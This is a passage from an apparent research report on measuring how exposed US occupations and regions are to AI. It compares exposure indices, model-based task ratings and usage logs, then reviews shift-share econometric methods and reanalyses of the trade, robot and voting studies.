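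The index covers 774 occupations, with scores standardized to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An occupation with a score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation more exposed than average. Because the scores are relative, the index can be used to rank occupations, but not to estimate what share of their work AI could do or how many jobs are at risk.

In 2020, Michael Webb used patents instead. He extracted verb-noun pairs from AI patents and checked how often the same pairs appeared in descriptions of each occupation's tasks. If many AI patents contained the pair "detect" and "fraud", for example, detecting fraud would count as an exposed task. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on those that are frequent, important and relevant to the job. The scores run from 0 to 1.49, with an average of 0.42. Inventors patent what they think is worth protecting,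 and many patents never become products.

Both scores predate ChatGPT. Researchers still use AIOE, partly because it agrees well with newer ratings, but Webb's score agrees less with the other measures. Adhikari (2026) reports in *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* that the Budget Lab at Yale left Webb's score out when it combined six other measures into one.

### Rating tasks one by one

The usual benchmark is a set of ratings that Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock released in 2023. For every task in O\*NET, human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality. There are four possible answers:

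- **E0:** no.
- **E1:** yes, with the language model alone.
- **E2:** yes, but only with additional software built around the model.
- **E3:** yes, if the system can also interpret images.

A task scores 1 for E1, 0.5 for E2 or E3, and 0 for E0. (Papers call this score β, but it is unrelated to the β for the effect of exposure in a shift-share regression.) An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task scores. If an office worker spends 20% of the day on E1 tasks, 60% on E2 tasks and 20% on E0 tasks, the score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.5.

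The 0.5 weight is a convention, and changing it can change how workers rank. The office worker's score would fall to 0.2 with no credit for software that does not yet exist, and rise to 0.8 with full credit. Another worker who spends 45% of the day on E1 tasks and the rest on E0 tasks scores 0.45 whatever the weight, and so ranks above the office worker if the weight is 0 but below if it is 0.5 or 1.

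Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the national totals with different weights, using both the 2023 ratings and a new set of their own. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Weight on tasks that need extra software or vision | 2023 ratings | New ratings, calibrated to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

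The same 2023 ratings of what AI can do can give 5.5 million or 74.1 million exposed workers, depending on the weight. Mouchel and colleagues consider the weight a value judgment that data cannot settle. For a forecast of displacement, however, it is at least partly an empirical question, because it depends on whether employers will build the missing software, which nobody knows yet.

Exposure scores also depend on which AI model does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models apply the same rubric to identical tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement on individual tasks was as low as 57%. In county-level estimates of AI's effect, one model's ratings produced a significant negative effect and another's produced a positive effect that was not significant. These results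 may be statistically compatible, but a forecaster who used only one model would not know that the conclusion depended on that choice.

In Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin and her co-authors call it circular to use an AI model to judge tasks, because AI is also what is being studied. The practice is common. TechEquity, an advocacy group, reviewed 28 widely cited studies in *AI & Jobs*. Thirteen of them found or predicted significant displacement, and more than half of those 13 had used an AI model to judge the tasks.

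### An updated set of ratings

Mouchel and colleagues tried to make the ratings more reliable. They used seven models that anyone can download and run, and asked them about a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. Each model received recent news and research about the task and facts about the workplace. It then had to divide the task into steps and base its rating on the step that takes most of the time. This prevents a small written component, such as a nurse's notes, from making a mainly physical task look exposed.

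The published scores include a plain average of the seven models and a version calibrated to observed use of Claude. Calibration lowered the score for general pediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05 and for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. It raised the score for paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86 and for market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. But only 7.6% of the tasks showed any Claude use by Anthropic's measure, so the fit favored whichever model gave the lowest ratings, and a single model ended up with half the total weight.

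Both versions distinguished physical from non-physical tasks better than the 2023 ratings did when tested against a classification that did not come from Anthropic. Part of that advantage came from their finer scale. With the new scores rounded to the three values used in 2023, the calibrated version did worse than the 2023 ratings. The update is more transparent and probably better at ranking tasks, but it does not establish how many workers are exposed.

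### Logs of actual use

AI companies can also observe what people ask their systems to do. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, researchers at the company combined Claude logs with the 2023 ratings in a measure they call observed exposure. Mouchel and colleagues give its formula, which in words is:

Task score = (at least 100 work-related uses: 1 or 0) × (rated 0.5 or higher in 2023: 1 or 0) × automation factor

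The automation factor ranges from 0.5, when people use Claude only as a helper, to 1, when they hand it the whole task. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by time spent. If data clerks spend 40% of their time on a task that Claude fully automates, 20% on one where it only helps, and the rest on tasks with no recorded use, their score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%, and data entry keyers reach 67%. About 30% of workers score zero, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic recorded enough use to cover only 33%. The gap exists partly because laws, software requirements and the need for people to check the results limit use, and partly because Anthropic cannot observe the use of other companies' products.

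Microsoft's score rates how applicable AI is to each occupation on a scale from 0 to 1, based on roughly 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant in September 2024. Like Anthropic's measure, it is weakened by relying on users who are not typical workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) calculated in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations generate 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones, although they make up only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but generate 0.7% of conversations.

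Yin and Ogut correct for this by dividing an occupation's score by its overrepresentation. Before the correction, statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries were among the most exposed occupations. Afterward, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers topped the ranking. The correction seems to rank large occupations higher because of their size, so it is not obviously a better guide to what AI can do in any one job. But it shows how much a score can depend on who uses a particular product.

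Logs are also a poor record of replacement, because they show people who have a job and use AI in it. If an insurer replaces its claims clerks with automated software from another supplier, the clerks stop generating conversations, and their occupation may look less exposed just as they lose their jobs. Yin and Ogut therefore regard platform data as better evidence of AI helping its users than of AI replacing workers.

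### Job advertisements

Researchers can also measure the share of job advertisements in each county or firm that list AI skills, such as machine learning. A county where 60 of 4,000 advertisements list them scores 1.5%. Because the data are local, researchers don't have to assume that an occupation is the same everywhere. The advertisements also show that employers are spending money on AI and not just experimenting with it.

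Bloom and Makridis point out that measures of local AI hiring capture specialized AI jobs and not the wider use of AI by other employees. A county where software companies are hiring machine learning engineers would score high, while a county whose call centers are about to buy an AI system from one of those companies might score zero. These measures could easily rank the two counties in the wrong order for displacement, which matters for the studies that relate local AI hiring to votes.

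### How the choice of score reorders two counties

An invented example shows how the choice of scores can change a map. In county X, 10% of workers are software developers and 5% are customer service agents. In county Y, 2% are developers and 15% are agents. All other jobs score zero. One set of scores represents what AI could do, with 0.8 for developers and 0.7 for agents. The other represents how much people use it, with 0.5 for developers and 0.2 for agents.

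| | County X | County Y | More exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI could do | 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.115 | 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.121 | Y |
| How much people use it | 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.060 | 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.040 | X |

X ranks first when the developers' score is more than 1.25 times the agents' score, and Y ranks first when it is less. The ratio is 1.14 in the first row and 2.5 in the second, so the order changes even though the counties are the same. Doubling every score would not change the order, so forecasters who disagree widely about the overall level of exposure can still rank the counties the same way, as long as they agree on the relative exposure of different jobs.

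The real scores often disagree on that point. Adhikari compared exposure scores with each occupation's share of Claude conversations and found that computing jobs use AI far more than their exposure predicts, while clerical jobs such as payroll and data entry use it less. Adhikari attributes the clerical gap to rigid company software, compliance rules and work that is mostly live conversation. Even measures based on the same company's logs can differ. Data entry keyers are among the most exposed workers by Anthropic's measure, which is based on whether their main tasks pass a threshold of use, but they account for a smaller share of conversations than their exposure predicts.

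Published maps differ in the same way. Muro and colleagues used Claude data for their county map, which favors places like X. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) instead maps the share of tasks that current AI systems could technically perform, for 151 million workers in more than 3,000 counties. It presents the results as demonstrations of a planning tool, not forecasts.

### How closely the scores agree

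Scores that measure technical possibility tend to agree. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the 2023 ratings and AIOE across 889 occupations, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports 0.83 between AIOE and a score of exposure to language models. A newer score in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) lowers the exposure of jobs with personal, legal or physical obstacles to automation, but its ranking still has a correlation of 0.84 with AIOE's.

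Agreement with actual use is weaker. Adhikari correlated each score with Claude use across 586 occupations:

| Exposure score | Correlation with Claude use | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 task ratings by GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 2023 task ratings by people | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Microsoft Copilot score | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| AIOE | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The rankings agree better than the amounts because use is concentrated in a few occupations, with about 45% of it coming from the most exposed tenth. This is a problem for a regional forecast because a shift-share measure multiplies job shares by the amounts, not the ranks. Mouchel and colleagues report a higher correlation, 0.64, between the 2023 ratings and Anthropic's observed exposure. But Anthropic uses those ratings to decide which tasks can count, so the two measures were bound to agree to some extent.

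Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite research by Bick and co-authors that found a correlation of about 0.67 between the 2023 ratings and the AI use workers reported in surveys. Yin and Ogut compared ten measures from AI platforms with a later survey by Bick's group and found no rank correlation above 0.41. The comparisons used different data, but they suggest that judgments of what AI could do may predict who uses it at work better than one company's logs do.

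### Whether exposure predicts employment

Anthropic compared its scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official projections for 2024 to 2034. An occupation with 10 percentage points more observed exposure had a projected growth rate 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship. The support for using logs is only modest, because the projections are expert opinions about the future, not outcomes. Yin and Ogut also found that 45% of the association disappeared after they corrected for who uses Claude. For forecasting backlash, the most useful test would be whether workers in high-scoring occupations later lost their jobs.

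So far, there have been few labor market effects for exposure measures to predict. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14% relative to 2022, but this result is only just statistically significant. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington research organization, tested five exposure measures and reached broadly the same conclusions with each. According to the summary in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, EIG found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations.

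Other estimates do depend on the score. Yin and Ogut repeated the same analysis of employment from 2015 to 2024, changing only the AI platform data. One standard deviation more exposure reduced employment after 2022 by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest consumer logs from Claude and by 0.22 points with the latest. Logs from Claude's enterprise customers produced a small, statistically insignificant increase. When the researchers corrected Anthropic's combined measure for the mix of users, its estimated effect shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate from Microsoft's data, whose users are closer to typical workers, shrank by 42% and remained significant.

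*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reviews a 2025 study by Frank and co-authors that examined a decade of exposure scores. No single score predicted an occupation's risk of unemployment well. A weighted combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation in risk, but the researchers chose the weights to favor the most informative scores, and a combination fitted to past unemployment may do worse at predicting future unemployment. Some pairs of scores were negatively correlated. These negative correlations conflict less than they appear to with the correlations above 0.8, because the study included older scores for machine learning and computerization, which rate different technologies.

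An exposure score can also predict losses that AI did not cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the decline in exposed occupations began before ChatGPT's release. Brookings cites another study that found the same pattern in job advertisements and suggested rising interest rates as the cause. Earlier fears about offshoring are another reason for caution. Anthropic notes that, by one prominent estimate, about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those occupations kept growing over the next decade.

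### From national scores to local workers

Nearly every county map applies one national score to each occupation. Such a map treats an office clerk at a technology company in Seattle and one at a school district in rural Mississippi as equally exposed, although their employers may adopt AI years apart. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, built a measure for 2010 to 2023 that also varies between firms and over time, but county maps lack that detail. The resulting errors are unlikely to be random, because places with many technology workers probably adopt AI sooner in their other jobs too. The errors may therefore bias the comparison between regions, whereas random errors would mostly blur it.

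When people work remotely, a county's measured exposure depends on where they are counted. Data from employers usually place a job at an office, while household surveys place workers where they live. Suppose county X has 100,000 jobs, and 4,000 of its 10,000 developers live in other counties and work remotely. If we count only the people who live in X, developers fall from 10% of workers to about 6%, and X's exposure based on the scores for actual use drops from 0.060 to 0.042, almost level with Y's 0.040. A political forecast should count workers at home because that is where they vote. A map built from employers' data may place discontented developers in the wrong district.

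Exposure scores also go out of date. A 2019 Brookings report drew on automation since 1980 to predict that routine physical and mental work would be most at risk, especially in rural areas. A second Brookings report, in 2025, found that generative AI mainly affects office work in big cities. *AI and American Dynamism* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, uses the two reports to show how quickly expert estimates become outdated. Someone who used the 2019 report to forecast backlash would have been watching the wrong counties by 2025, and better robots could again change which places are most exposed.

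The 2023 ratings have the same problem on a smaller scale. They describe the language models of early 2023, but economists were still using the ratings in 2026. Scores based on logs are newer, but they change with a company's customers as well as its technology. Between Anthropic's first and fifth data releases, 14 months apart, the rankings correlated at 0.85, yet 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute much of this to new products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, and to the users they attracted. Regional studies usually hold job shares at their levels from before a shock begins, but the AI shock keeps changing.

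### Workers' capacity to adapt

Two people can lose the same kind of work to AI and fare very differently. Manning and Aguirre tried to measure this by giving 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the US workforce, a score for adaptive capacity. By this they mean how well workers could get through a job loss if one came. They combined four characteristics of the people in each occupation:

- **Savings:** the median worker's liquid wealth after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses.
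- **Transferable skills:** how closely the job's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Local job density:** how many workers per square mile there are in the areas where members of the occupation live.
- **Age:** the share who are 55 or older, which lowers the score because older workers find new jobs less easily.

They standardized each characteristic, averaged the four, counting the share of older workers as a negative, and converted the result into a percentile. If an occupation is 0.8 standard deviations above average in savings, 0.2 in skills, 0.4 in density and 0.6 in its share of older workers, the average is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.6) / 4, or 0.2. Equal weights are simple, but nothing shows that the four characteristics matter equally.

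More exposed workers tend to be better able to adapt, with a correlation of 0.50 between the 2023 ratings and adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Secretaries and administrative assistants outside legal, medical and executive offices have an exposure score of 59% and are at the 14th percentile for capacity. Marketing managers have almost the same exposure score, 60%, but rank at the top for capacity.

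It is uncertain whether secretaries or marketing managers would cause more backlash. Secretaries would probably suffer larger and longer losses. Marketing managers have more money to donate to campaigns, but they may find new jobs before they become angry enough to donate. The index also relies on research into ordinary layoffs. Manning and Aguirre warn that if AI displaced many clerical workers at once, even jobs with little AI exposure could become crowded, for example if those workers all sought work in child care.

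Vulnerable workers are distributed quite differently from exposed ones. Muro and colleagues name several highly exposed counties as possible centers of anxiety, including San Francisco, Santa Clara County (which contains San Jose) and King County (which contains Seattle). Yet the share of workers with high exposure and low capacity is below average in all three cities, at 2.9% to 3.4%. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerks.

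The differences between places are also small. Across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, the share of these vulnerable workers averages 3.9%, and 90% of areas fall between 3.1% and 5.2%. The top of that range is only about 1.7 times the bottom. Exposure to Chinese imports differed more even over a narrower range, with a commuting zone at the 75th percentile twice as exposed as one at the 25th. Clerical jobs exist almost everywhere, so displaced clerks may find similar work nearby if only some employers automate. This even spread also means that methods based on regional differences have much less variation to use than they had for trade.

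## When a shift-share estimate can be trusted

Forecasting backlash from an exposure map requires an estimate of β, the effect of a unit of exposure on jobs or votes. That estimate is causal only if nothing else explains why more exposed regions changed differently. Places with different jobs also differ in schooling, age and much else, and any of these may change how they vote. Economists used shift-share measures for decades before they identified two conditions, either of which is enough to rule out such causes. Share exogeneity concerns the regions' job shares, and shock exogeneity concerns the national shocks. Researchers have to choose which condition to rely on, because the two call for different tests and different margins of error.

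### Share exogeneity

Share exogeneity is the assumption that each industry's share of local jobs is unrelated to other causes of change in the outcome. Under this assumption, furniture towns can be poorer or more conservative than other towns, but without the import shock, their employment or votes would have changed by the same amount as everywhere else. The same must be true for every industry that matters to the result.

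The assumption is easiest to believe when the shares measure exposure to only one thing. Borusyak and colleagues give the example of the Mariel boatlift, which brought a sudden wave of Cuban migrants to the United States. Places where many Cubans already lived could expect more of the new arrivals, and the earlier Cuban share of the population has few obvious links to other changes in demand for migrant labor. A region's share of furniture workers, by contrast, measures exposure to anything that affects furniture making, including imports, robots and changes in taste.

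Borusyak and colleagues call such shares "generic" and consider share exogeneity implausible for them. If the studies of Chinese imports and robots both relied on that assumption, they would contradict each other, because each would require the local industry mix to affect jobs only through its own shock.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020), in *Online Appendix for Bartik Instruments*, defend the assumption more than Borusyak and colleagues do, and show how to find the industries on which an estimate depends. (A Bartik instrument is a shift-share instrument under another name, after the economist Timothy Bartik.) An economist could use the share of furniture workers alone as the instrument, then the share of electronics workers alone, and so on, and get a separate estimate each time. The shift-share estimate is a weighted average of them all:

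β = Σ_k α_k × β_k

β_k is the estimate from industry k alone, and α_k is its Rotemberg weight. The weights add up to 1. Without control variables, the formula is:

α_k = g_k × cov(s_k, X) / Σ_j g_j × cov(s_j, X)

Here cov(s_k, X) is the covariance across regions between the industry's share and measured exposure. An industry gets a large weight if its shock is large and places with more of that industry are much more exposed overall.

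Take the furniture and electronics industries again, with shocks of $5,000 and $2,000, and suppose the furniture share's covariance with exposure is twice that of the electronics share. Multiplying each shock by its share's covariance gives products in the ratio 10 to 2, so the weights are 0.83 and 0.17. If the separate estimates are −2 and −5, the combined estimate is −2.5. If some other cause made the furniture estimate wrong by one point, the combined estimate would be wrong by 0.83 points. The same error in the electronics estimate would shift it by only 0.17. Researchers therefore need to defend the shares with the largest weights most carefully.

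### The industries behind the China estimate

The 2013 study of Chinese imports found that each additional $1,000 of imports per worker reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 0.60 percentage points. It used 397 industries, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that five of them carry about half the positive weight:

| Industry | Rotemberg weight | Estimate from this industry alone | 95% confidence interval |
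|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computers | 0.183 | −0.62 | −1.50 to −0.20 |
| Games and toys | 0.138 | −0.13 | −0.60 to 0.30 |
| Household audio and video | 0.085 | 0.17 | −0.20 to 1.80 |
| Telephone apparatus | 0.066 | −0.32 | unbounded |
| Computer peripherals | 0.060 | −0.30 | −1.20 to −0.20 |

Apart from toys, these are innovative industries, not the low-skill, labor-intensive ones that people associate with Chinese competition, so new technology could plausibly have cut jobs in them at the same time. The size of the shocks explains less than a fifth of the variation in the weights, so it is a poor guide to which industries matter.

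Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tested whether the shares were related to other causes of job loss. Computer manufacturing was concentrated in places with more college graduates, so any other trend in educated places could distort the estimate. They also checked whether places with more of each industry had followed a different path before the imports arrived. Economists hope to see no difference until the shock and a clear one afterward. The computer industries came closest to this pattern, with no effect in 1990 or 2000 and a sharp drop by 2007, although they showed significant differences in 1980. Toys, audio equipment and telephones did not fit it.

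A further test compares estimates that combine the industries in different ways. If every share is a valid instrument and imports have the same effect everywhere, the estimates should be similar. With controls included, they ranged from −0.21 to a very imprecise −1.94, and formal tests rejected the hypothesis that all the industries give the same estimate. Some shares may be invalid, or losing a dollar of toy production may affect a region differently from losing a dollar of computer production. Either way, share exogeneity is a weak basis for the China estimate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that it would be stronger if researchers kept only the industries in which China had clearly become more productive.

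### Shock exogeneity

Under shock exogeneity, the shocks must be as good as random across many industries, but the shares can be related to anything. Borusyak and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery that assigns a subsidy to each industry. Regions that specialize in high-skill industries may differ from others in many ways, but if the subsidies don't depend on skill, those regions will on average receive the same subsidy as other regions.

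Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, derive the condition by changing the order of a sum. Let u_i stand for everything else that changes the outcome in region i. An estimate is biased if exposure tends to be high where u_i is high, that is, if the sum of X_i × u_i over all regions differs systematically from zero. Since X_i is itself a sum over industries:

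Σ_i X_i × u_i = Σ_k g_k × (Σ_i s_ik × u_i)

The bracket on the right adds up the other causes of change in the places where industry k employs people. A study of 722 regions is therefore, in effect, a comparison of industries, and it is valid if the industries with large shocks are not concentrated in places that were changing for other reasons.

There must also be many industries, because even a fair lottery can favor one kind of region by chance if it has only a few tickets. What counts is how evenly employment is spread among them, which economists measure with the effective number of shocks:

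Effective number = 1 / Σ_k s_k²

s_k is industry k's average share across regions, rescaled so that the shares total 1. Ten industries of equal size give 1 / (10 × 0.1²), or 10. If one industry instead has 70% of the workers and the other nine split the remaining 30% equally, the effective number is 1 / (0.49 + 0.01), or 2.

For Chinese imports, the effective number of shocks depends on whether services count as an industry with a shock of zero. Services employed 72% of workers in the first period and 80% in the second. Including them gives an effective number of 3.5 over the two periods, which is far too few. Within manufacturing alone it is 191.6, or 58.4 if closely related industries count as one. In simulations by Borusyak and colleagues, an effective number of 20 was tolerable: a test at the 5% level gave false positives about 7% of the time. So the trade studies have enough shocks if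 they compare manufacturing industries only with one another.

### The control for incomplete shares

Keeping services out of the comparison requires controlling for each region's manufacturing share of employment. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2023), in *Design-Based Identification with Formula Instruments*, show that random shocks do not guarantee random exposure. Suppose a lottery gives each manufacturing industry a shock that averages $1,000 per worker. Across draws, a region with 40% of its workers in manufacturing will have an average exposure of $400 per worker, and a region with 10% will have $100. Exposure then partly measures how much manufacturing a region has, and manufacturing regions were losing jobs for many other reasons.

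The remedy is to control for the sum of the shares, which here is the manufacturing share of employment, so that the study compares regions with equally large manufacturing sectors. If the average shock changes between periods, the control has to vary by period.

The 2013 study controlled for a manufacturing share, but measured it at the start of each period, while the instrument used shares from ten years earlier. When Borusyak and colleagues matched the dates, the estimate shrank slightly, from −0.60 to −0.49. When they also let the control vary by period, it shrank to −0.27, with a standard error of 0.10. Chinese import growth and the decline of American manufacturing both sped up after 2000, and the original specification treated all of that coincidence as an effect of trade. The effect is still statistically significant, but less than half the size other researchers usually quote.

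Borusyak and colleagues also tested whether the shocks looked random, and the data passed ten of the twelve tests. Industries with larger shocks did not differ significantly in their wages, their use of production workers or their investment in computers. The two failed tests showed that exposed regions had more foreign-born residents and that their manufacturing employment had grown faster in the 1970s, though not in the 1980s.

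Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues still doubt that Chinese exports could be random across a whole economy. They cite an earlier version of the same analysis, in which comparing industries only within about 20 broad groups cut the estimate to a sixth of its size. In the later version, comparing industries within ten even broader groups left the estimate at −0.31. Imports probably reduced manufacturing employment in exposed places, but the size of the estimated effect depends on which industries researchers regard as comparable.

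### Random shocks that look significant

Even an unbiased estimate can mislead if its reported margin of error is too small. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2019) demonstrated this in *Shift-Share Designs* with random shocks that could not have affected anything. They took real changes in employment and wages between 2000 and 2007 in 722 commuting zones, and real job shares in 396 manufacturing industries. They then drew a random number for each industry, calculated each zone's exposure to these shocks, and tested whether exposure affected employment or wages. They repeated this 30,000 times.

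In samples where the true effect is zero, a test at the 5% level should find an effect about 5% of the time, but the usual tests found one far more often. Robust standard errors treat zones as independent, while clustered ones allow for similarities between zones in the same state.

| Outcome | False positives, robust | False positives, clustered by state |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | 48.5% | 38.1% |
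| Manufacturing employment | 55.7% | 44.8% |
| Other employment | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Average weekly wage | 47.3% | 34.2% |

The tests fail because zones with similar industries are exposed to many of the same shocks besides the one under study. If lumber prices rise or Americans buy less furniture, furniture towns in North Carolina and Mississippi will both lose jobs, even though they are in different states. If the computer happens to draw a large number for furniture, that number will appear to reduce employment in all of those towns. A conventional test counts each town as a separate piece of evidence, when together they are closer to a single piece.

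Adão and colleagues' correction groups regions by industry instead of by geography. If every region had only one industry, the correction could treat all the furniture towns as one cluster and all the toy towns as another. Real regions have several industries, so for each industry the correction adds up the unexplained part of every region's outcome, weighted by the industry's share in that region, and calculates the standard error from those totals. Borusyak and colleagues reach a similar result by converting the regional data into averages for each industry and running the regression on industries. The estimate stays the same, but its standard error now reflects the number of shocks.

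In the same experiment, the corrected tests had false-positive rates close to 5%. They still produced too many false positives when there were few industries or one was much larger than the rest, but fewer than the usual tests did. Applied to Chinese imports, the correction widened the confidence intervals for local labor market effects by 23% to 66%, and the effects remained significant.

The correction could more easily make estimates of political effects statistically insignificant. The interval for the effect of Chinese imports on the probability of electing a Republican begins just above zero, and widening it by just 23% would make it include zero. Adão and colleagues did not test voting outcomes, but places with the same industries probably share political influences, such as a strong union or a national campaign aimed at their industry, as well as economic ones.

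### Reanalyzing European nationalism

Political scientists have adopted the method faster than they have adopted these precautions. Park (2025), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, reviewed 35 articles from the field's journals, 29 of them published since 2020. Sixteen were about trade and only five about American politics. Few of the recent articles discussed their assumptions in detail or tested them. Most relied on share exogeneity, knowingly or not, including articles on trade, where economists generally consider shock exogeneity more suitable. Park died in December 2025, and his advisors posted the manuscript unfinished. It puts the proportion of articles since 2021 that cite either exogeneity condition at about half in one place and a third in another.

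Park then reanalyzed a prominent 2018 study in which Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that Chinese imports moved voters in western Europe toward nationalist and far-right parties. The study covered elections in 15 countries from 1988 to 2007. They measured each region's exposure from its employment in 14 industries and the growth of Chinese imports per worker, and used Chinese exports to the United States as the instrument.

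The public files contained each region's total exposure but not the shares and shocks behind it, so Park rebuilt those from other statistics for 2001 to 2007. His exposure measure and instrument had correlations of 0.87 and 0.90 with the originals. He set the shock to zero where a country barely had the industry, because dividing American imports by the workforce of a small European industry can produce enormous numbers. This affected 24% of the shocks. He also added controls that compare each shock only with what was typical for that industry in that country and for that year, because a given amount of trade produces a larger shock per worker in a small country.

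The table gives the estimated effect of imports on how nationalist the parties were that a place voted for, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Median party | Average party, weighted by votes |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, by electoral district | 0.765 (0.277) | 0.311 (0.113) |
| By region, with errors calculated from the shocks | 0.646 (0.207) | 0.317 (0.098) |
| The same, with controls for typical shocks | 3.636 (10.981) | −0.735 (2.544) |

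Both estimates lose statistical significance only in the last row. Park also attributes this to the new standard errors, saying they were larger and the effects much smaller. His results do not support this, since in the middle row the estimates are close to the originals and the standard errors are no larger. The loss of significance comes from the controls, which left the instrument almost unable to predict exposure. Its F-statistic fell from 67 to 0.13, far below the usual minimum of 10.

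An instrument that weak cannot show that imports had no effect. With a standard error of 10.981, the estimate is compatible with the original one, with zero and with an effect many times larger. If Park's controls are necessary, these data contain too little independent variation to measure the effect. That would be a serious problem for the original causal claim, but not evidence against it. Park wrote that the main lesson was the importance of correct statistical procedure "rather than a reversal of the authors' substantive findings". He also had only seven of the twenty years of data, and his draft lacks a description of his estimation procedure.

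### Robots and the car industry

Robot statistics are broken down into only about 20 broad industries, so the effective number of shocks in a robot study cannot exceed about 20 in any one period, while trade studies have hundreds of industries. The car industry also dominates, with 38% of the robots.

The effective number would not show this dominance, because it depends only on how workers are spread across industries, not on the size of the shocks. If 20 industries have equal employment, and 19 of them add one robot per thousand workers while the car industry adds 30, the effective number is 20, yet nearly all the differences in exposure come from cars. Borusyak and colleagues note that Rotemberg weights do reflect such an extreme shock, so they are worth calculating even in a study that relies on shock exogeneity.

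When the car industry accounts for most of the differences in robot exposure, a study comes close to comparing the Detroit region and a few similar places with everywhere else. Anything else that happened to those places then looks like an effect of robots. Barack Obama's administration rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2009, and in 2012 he ran against Mitt Romney, who had opposed the rescue. If gratitude won Obama extra votes in car-making counties, the Republican share there would have rebounded in 2016 even without any new robots. Frey and colleagues measured the change in that share from 2012 to 2016, so their estimate could include some of this rebound. An estimate that stayed about the same with the car industry left out would be much more convincing.

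The findings on robots and employment are more credible, because Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for earlier trends and for overlap with Chinese imports and found little of either.

### AI exposure, education and city size

AI exposure is a harder case than either. Educated office workers in large cities hold many of the most exposed jobs, so the places most exposed to AI tend to be densely populated and have many college graduates. Education and density were both related to changes in voting years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as educated places moved toward the Democrats and many less educated ones moved toward the Republicans.

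Suppose AI has no effect on votes, but between two elections the Democratic share rises by one point more for every ten percentage points of college graduates in a county. Suppose also that a county one standard deviation more exposed to AI has eight percentage points more graduates. A regression of the change in Democratic share on exposure would then show a false effect of 0.8 points per standard deviation, and with 3,000 counties the estimate could be highly significant.

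A simple county map of AI exposure cannot assume share exogeneity, because the shares of lawyers, programmers and office clerks are as generic as industry shares. They also measure exposure to remote work, rising interest rates, housing costs and the parties' changing appeal to graduates. Any one of these could change votes in the same counties as AI.

The case for shock exogeneity is weaker than it appears from the number of occupations in the O\*NET database, which lists more than 900, because their scores were not assigned at random. Accountants, auditors and financial analysts all score high because they do similar work, and roofers and carpenters both score low for the same reason. If scores are independent only between the 23 major groups in the official classification of occupations, the effective number of shocks is at most 23. Office and administrative jobs make up one of the largest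 groups and have high scores, so they account for much of the variation, as the car industry does for robot exposure. Even a large number of shocks would not help if scores rise with schooling, because the shocks would then be larger in the occupations whose members were already changing how they vote.

An instrument like the one used for trade, based on how much workers in Germany or Japan use AI, would remove some confounding specific to the United States. It would not separate the effect of AI exposure from the effects of education and office work, because exposed workers in those countries, such as accountants, are also educated office workers.

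AI also makes it harder to average effects across regions. Park points out that, under share exogeneity, a shift-share estimate is a sensible average of differing regional effects only if those effects all have the same sign and no Rotemberg weight is negative. Imports from China plausibly reduced manufacturing jobs wherever they had an effect, but AI may create jobs in San Francisco while eliminating them in a city of call centers. A single β could then fail to describe the effect in either place.

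### What controls and earlier elections can do

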